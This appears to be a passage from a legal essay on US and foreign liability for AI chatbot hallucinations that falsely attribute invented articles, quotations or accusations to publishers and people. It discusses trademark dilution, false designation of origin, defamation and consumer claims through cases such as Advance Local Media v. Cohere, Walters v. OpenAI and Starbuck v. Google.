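Stein's ruling on the summary judgment motions won't settle the dilution questions the court left undecided, because the Times's case no longer includes a dilution claim. OpenAI (2026) filed its brief in the news cases on 4 September, four weeks after the dilution claims ended.

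### The chat logs

The Times obtained records that could show how often ChatGPT produces false attributions in ordinary use. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who has handled disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to turn over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI says the Times originally demanded 1.4 billion. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only those conversations involving the publishers' works. According to a press report that Currier quotes, Stein rejected this and upheld Wang's order because no case law required her to choose the least burdensome option.

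OpenAI's narrower search might have missed many false attributions, because an invented article isn't one of the publisher's works. With the whole sample, an analyst could find every answer that names the Times and check it against the newspaper's archive. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a false attribution to the Times, the sample would include about 2,000 such conversations.

No such count appears to be public, and the fight over the logs has mostly been about copying. OpenAI says the Times wanted to look for users getting around its paywall. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, all from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) says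 the publishers asked for sanctions in July over evidence that they say OpenAI withheld.

The Times may have searched the logs for false attributions and found few, or it may never have looked. Its decision to drop Count VII is consistent with either possibility, and gives it much less reason to search the logs now. Outside researchers can't easily search them either, because OpenAI provided them under tight access controls.

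## Other legal routes to liability for invented content

Trademark dilution was the Times's only claim about invented content in 2023, but other claims are available. An invented answer can harm the source it names, a person it describes, or a reader who acts on it, and US law treats each differently.

| Who can sue | Claim | What they must prove | Fault required | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
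| The source, if its mark is famous | Dilution | Likely harm to the mark | None for an injunction; wilful intent for money | Injunction |
| The source, famous or not | False designation of origin | A valid mark, used in commerce, and likely confusion about who made or approved something | None | Injunction, and sometimes profits or damages |
| The person described | Defamation | A false and damaging statement of fact that reached someone else | Usually negligence; for public figures, knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard for the truth | Damages |
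| The reader | Negligent misrepresentation | A duty of care, false information, reasonable reliance and a loss | Negligence | Compensation |
| The reader | Deceptive practices, under New York's consumer law | Materially misleading conduct towards consumers, and an injury | None | Actual loss or $50, whichever is greater |

### False designation of origin

False designation of origin suits the facts better than dilution does, because a false attribution mostly hurts a newspaper when readers believe it. The publisher must show that confusion is likely, but not that its name is famous. Money is also easier to get, because the Supreme Court held in *Romag Fasteners v. Fossil* (2020) that a trademark owner can recover an infringer's profits without proving wilfulness, though courts still give wilfulness heavy weight.

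The most important ruling so far is *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, from November 2025. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, The Guardian and Politico, sued Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. Its Command model can look up web pages before it answers. The publishers alleged that when a user switched this feature off and asked for a particular article, Command often made up the whole text and put the publisher's name on it. They sued for trademark infringement and false designation of origin, which courts judge by the same test. They did not claim dilution, which was sensible because some of them, such as the publisher of Cleveland's Plain Dealer, might have struggled to prove national fame.

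Cohere argued that it hadn't used the publishers' names in commerce, because customers pay for access to the model, not for any particular answer. Judge McMahon thought it was enough that the names appeared in a free trial meant to attract paying customers. She added that invented articles could draw traffic and subscriptions away from the publishers.

Cohere also objected that the publishers hadn't identified any confused readers. McMahon replied that they didn't need to at this stage, because the names in Command's answers were indistinguishable from the publishers' registered marks. She found confusion especially likely because publishers had announced licensing deals with other AI companies. A reader who has heard of those deals has some reason to think an article in a chatbot's answer is genuine.

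Cohere's last defence was nominative use. It said it had only named the source of what the user requested. The publishers answered that, by this logic, anyone could use Chanel's name to identify handbags that Chanel didn't make. McMahon agreed and called the case "a classic passing-off claim", meaning that Cohere had allegedly presented its own product as someone else's. She also rejected an argument based on *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), in which the Supreme Court limited claims for the reverse wrong, presenting someone else's work as one's own.

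In *Cited and Indicted*, the law firm Thompson Coburn suggests that this may be the first decision to hold that misattributed hallucinations can create liability under the Lanham Act. The firm also says that McMahon found the nominative use defence inapplicable, but she wrote only that she was "doubtful" about it and declined to decide it on a motion to dismiss. Cohere can therefore raise it again once there is evidence.

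Her reasoning would help the Times most with the invented Amazon paragraph, which is the closest of its examples to a false label. It would help much less with the office chair answer, in which Wirecutter seemed to approve a La-Z-Boy, a chair OpenAI doesn't sell. The Lanham Act's false advertising provision covers misstatements about another company's business, but only in commercial advertising or promotion, and an answer to a shopper's question probably doesn't count as either.

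### The later publisher suits

Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity in September 2025. Crosby's firm, Susman Godfrey, filed the suit, according to *Perplexity AI Sued for Copyright Infringement By Encyclopaedia Britannica and Miriam-Webster* (Morgante, 2025). The filing connects the firm to the later version of the argument, but it doesn't show that Crosby himself works on the case.

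Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Britannica v. Perplexity Complaint* (2025) objects to Perplexity "displaying" hallucinations "alongside Plaintiffs' famous trademarks". The new element is the page design. *Citation frustration* (Patel, 2025) singles out the logos, source panels and summaries that surround an AI answer. In the Times's 2023 examples, the model mostly named the newspaper in its text. A logo beside the answer looks more like a label on a product, and the company chose to put it there. But a source panel usually includes a link, so readers can check the answer more easily than they could in the office chair example.

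The trademark part of that suit passed its first stage unchallenged. *Perplexity Asks Judge To Toss User AI Output Claim* (Weld, 2025) reported that in November 2025 Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss only the claim about copyright in its answers. Britannica opposed the request later that month.

The Times's own suit against Perplexity, filed in December 2025, has met more resistance. The Times added claims of false designation of origin and ordinary trademark infringement to its dilution claim, but its examples are weaker than those in its 2023 complaint. Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motions to Dismiss* (2026) states that the complaint has only two examples of hallucination, one about Wirecutter and one about The Athletic, the Times's sports site, and that neither attributes anything false to The New York Times itself. If that is right, it is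 a surprising gap in a case about the newspaper's name, though the Times could easily fill it if such answers are common.

Perplexity argued that its case differs from *Cohere* because Cohere had shown the publishers' marks in its advertising, and the Times hadn't accused Perplexity of doing so. This reading of *Cohere* is too narrow, because McMahon also relied on the loss of readers and subscribers. The Times and the Chicago Tribune, which has a parallel suit, opposed the motion in May 2026, arguing that Perplexity can't blame users for what its own system writes, according to Law360. Even if Judge Loretta Preska dismisses the Times's trademark claims, the Tribune's similar claims will remain, because Perplexity didn't challenge them.

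Britannica and Merriam-Webster also sued OpenAI in 2026. Reed Smith, the law firm where Patel works, reports that the two publishers plead false designation and dilution over invented text that ChatGPT attributes to them. Their dilution claim includes blurring, which the Times left out. No court appears to have ruled on these claims yet.

Britannica also objects when ChatGPT leaves out or changes parts of Britannica's content without telling the user, and the Times makes a similar complaint about Perplexity. This is the least convincing extension of the 2023 theory, because every summary leaves something out. If not disclosing omissions made a summary a false designation, even a careful summary that named its source would risk liability.

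Other publishers have made trademark claims against Perplexity without getting a ruling on hallucination. Dow Jones and the New York Post pleaded false designation and dilution, but the August 2025 decision in their case concerned jurisdiction and venue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can’t Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens noted that CNN's 2026 suit also includes trademark claims.

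### The person falsely described

Defamation is the obvious claim for someone a chatbot accuses of a crime. Mark Walters, an American radio host, brought the best-known case. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first said it couldn't open the link, the ABA Journal reports. After more questions, it invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled money from the group. Riehl found within about ninety minutes that the accusation was false and never published it.

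Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia's Gwinnett County Superior Court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three grounds. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, because Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT makes things up. She also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters said it was negligent to release a product that OpenAI knew would hallucinate, but Cason thought this would make the company liable for every error, however careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. He had no evidence of that and didn't rebut OpenAI's expert on its safeguards. Finally, Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damages.

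The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought the case was so weak that it offers only limited lessons. He wrote that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, all lawsuits of this kind will fail. Cason's ruling doesn't go that far, because it depended on what Riehl knew. Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, expects the disclaimer argument to weaken as people come to trust AI with everyday decisions.

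Walters might have done better with a more specific theory of fault. Wang and Musser's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal* describes a brief that a New York University law clinic filed in the case. The clinic suggested that a plaintiff could prove negligence by showing that a different design would have reduced hallucinations without making the product less useful, or that the company had failed to monitor its outputs. Under this approach, AI companies could be liable for some mistakes but not all.

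A company has a weaker defense if it has already received a complaint about a particular falsehood. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. He had complained publicly about earlier falsehoods in 2023 and had written to Google's legal department twice before these statements appeared. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). She distinguished *Walters* partly because Starbuck had notified Google, which could help to prove actual malice. She also declined to consider Google's disclaimers without evidence of what users had seen.

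The ruling is only a first step, because Delaware courts ask at this stage whether success is possible, which is a lower bar than federal courts use. Adams accepted for now an allegation that Google's AI had generated a statement that it gave false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. At trial, that statement should count for very little without Google's records to support it, since a model can invent numbers as well as accusations.

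Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has evidence of lost business, which Walters lacked. Customers cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). There was no such lawsuit. The company is seeking more than $100 million, and a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

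Courts elsewhere may be more willing to impose liability. In 2026 a Munich court held Google directly responsible for AI search summaries that wrongly linked two local publishers to scams, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The court issued a temporary injunction, and Security Management reports that Google will appeal.

Defamation law would help only a little with the Times's examples. Moira Forbes could sue over the invented quotations only if they made her look bad. The Times could argue that the red wine answer made it look careless about health, but it would probably have to prove actual malice, a rule from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964).

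### The reader who relied on the answer

Readers may suffer the most direct harm but have the weakest claim. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court said that a consumer who buys a disappointing product because of a false advertisement can't sue under the Lanham Act, which protects commercial interests. Someone who bought the La-Z-Boy after reading in ChatGPT's output that Wirecutter recommended it would have to sue under another law.

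In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. But Air Canada was advising its own customer about its own prices. OpenAI could argue that it owes no similar duty to everyone who asks ChatGPT about chairs, and that its warnings make it unreasonable to rely on an answer without checking it.

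American courts have also been reluctant to hold publishers liable for bad information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court ruled that its publisher had no duty to check the contents. An AI company is easier to blame because its own model generates the text, whereas Putnam published a book that others wrote. New York's consumer law avoids the question of duty, but few people would hire a lawyer over a single bad purchase, such as a chair, so a class action or a suit by the state attorney general would be more realistic.

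### The dispute over using trademark law

The best practical argument for trademark claims is that they don't depend on copyright. Rijo reports that publishers with claims over 10.8 million works are waiting to learn whether OpenAI's copying was fair use. Reed Smith points out that Britannica's trademark theory could apply even if the training was fair use or OpenAI had paid for a licence. This is right, because the right to train on an encyclopedia doesn't include the right to invent entries and put its name on them.

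There is also a good economic argument. William Landes and Richard Posner explained in *Trademark Law: An Economic Perspective* (1987) that trademarks save buyers from having to investigate quality themselves. Newspapers' names work this way too, since few readers can check a report about medicine or war. If chatbots regularly put those names on invented text, the names become less useful to everyone, including people who never read the Times.

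Trademark law helps readers only when a brand owner sues, and it does little for sources without a brand. If a chatbot credits an invented study to an obscure biologist, she will rarely have a trademark to enforce, though the false citation could hurt her more than one invented headline hurts the Times. Critics are right that dilution law benefits only famous names, but false designation claims can also help lesser-known ones, as the regional publishers in *Cohere* show.

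Mark Lemley and Mark McKenna, in *Irrelevant Confusion* (2010), argued that courts had stretched trademark law to cover confusion that doesn't affect what people buy. They wanted the law to focus on confusion about who made a product or stands behind its quality. Applied to chatbots, their test would probably allow a trademark claim over the invented Amazon paragraph and leave the claim over the office chairs to defamation or consumer law.

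Another difficulty is that a trademark claim would let Wirecutter avoid proving fault, whereas a defamation claim would require it to prove at least negligence. Not requiring fault is reasonable when a company puts another's name on its own article, because trademark law has long treated false labels strictly. It is harder to justify when the complaint is really that a chatbot described someone's views inaccurately. Newspapers also make that mistake and would not want to be strictly liable for it.

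Trademark liability could also discourage truthful references. William McGeveran argued in *Rethinking Trademark Fair Use* (2008) that people who use trademarks lawfully often give in because proving a fair use defence takes too long and costs too much. McMahon's decision to postpone the nominative use question shows how this can happen, though she had good reason to wait for evidence. Reed Smith already advises developers to suppress or flag brand names unless the model can pair them with reliable source links. Flagging does little harm, but suppression would remove some accurate citations along with the false ones.

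Suppression might not even help the reader. If Bing Chat had recommended red wine for the heart without mentioning the Times, the newspaper would have had nothing to complain about, but the advice would still have been wrong.
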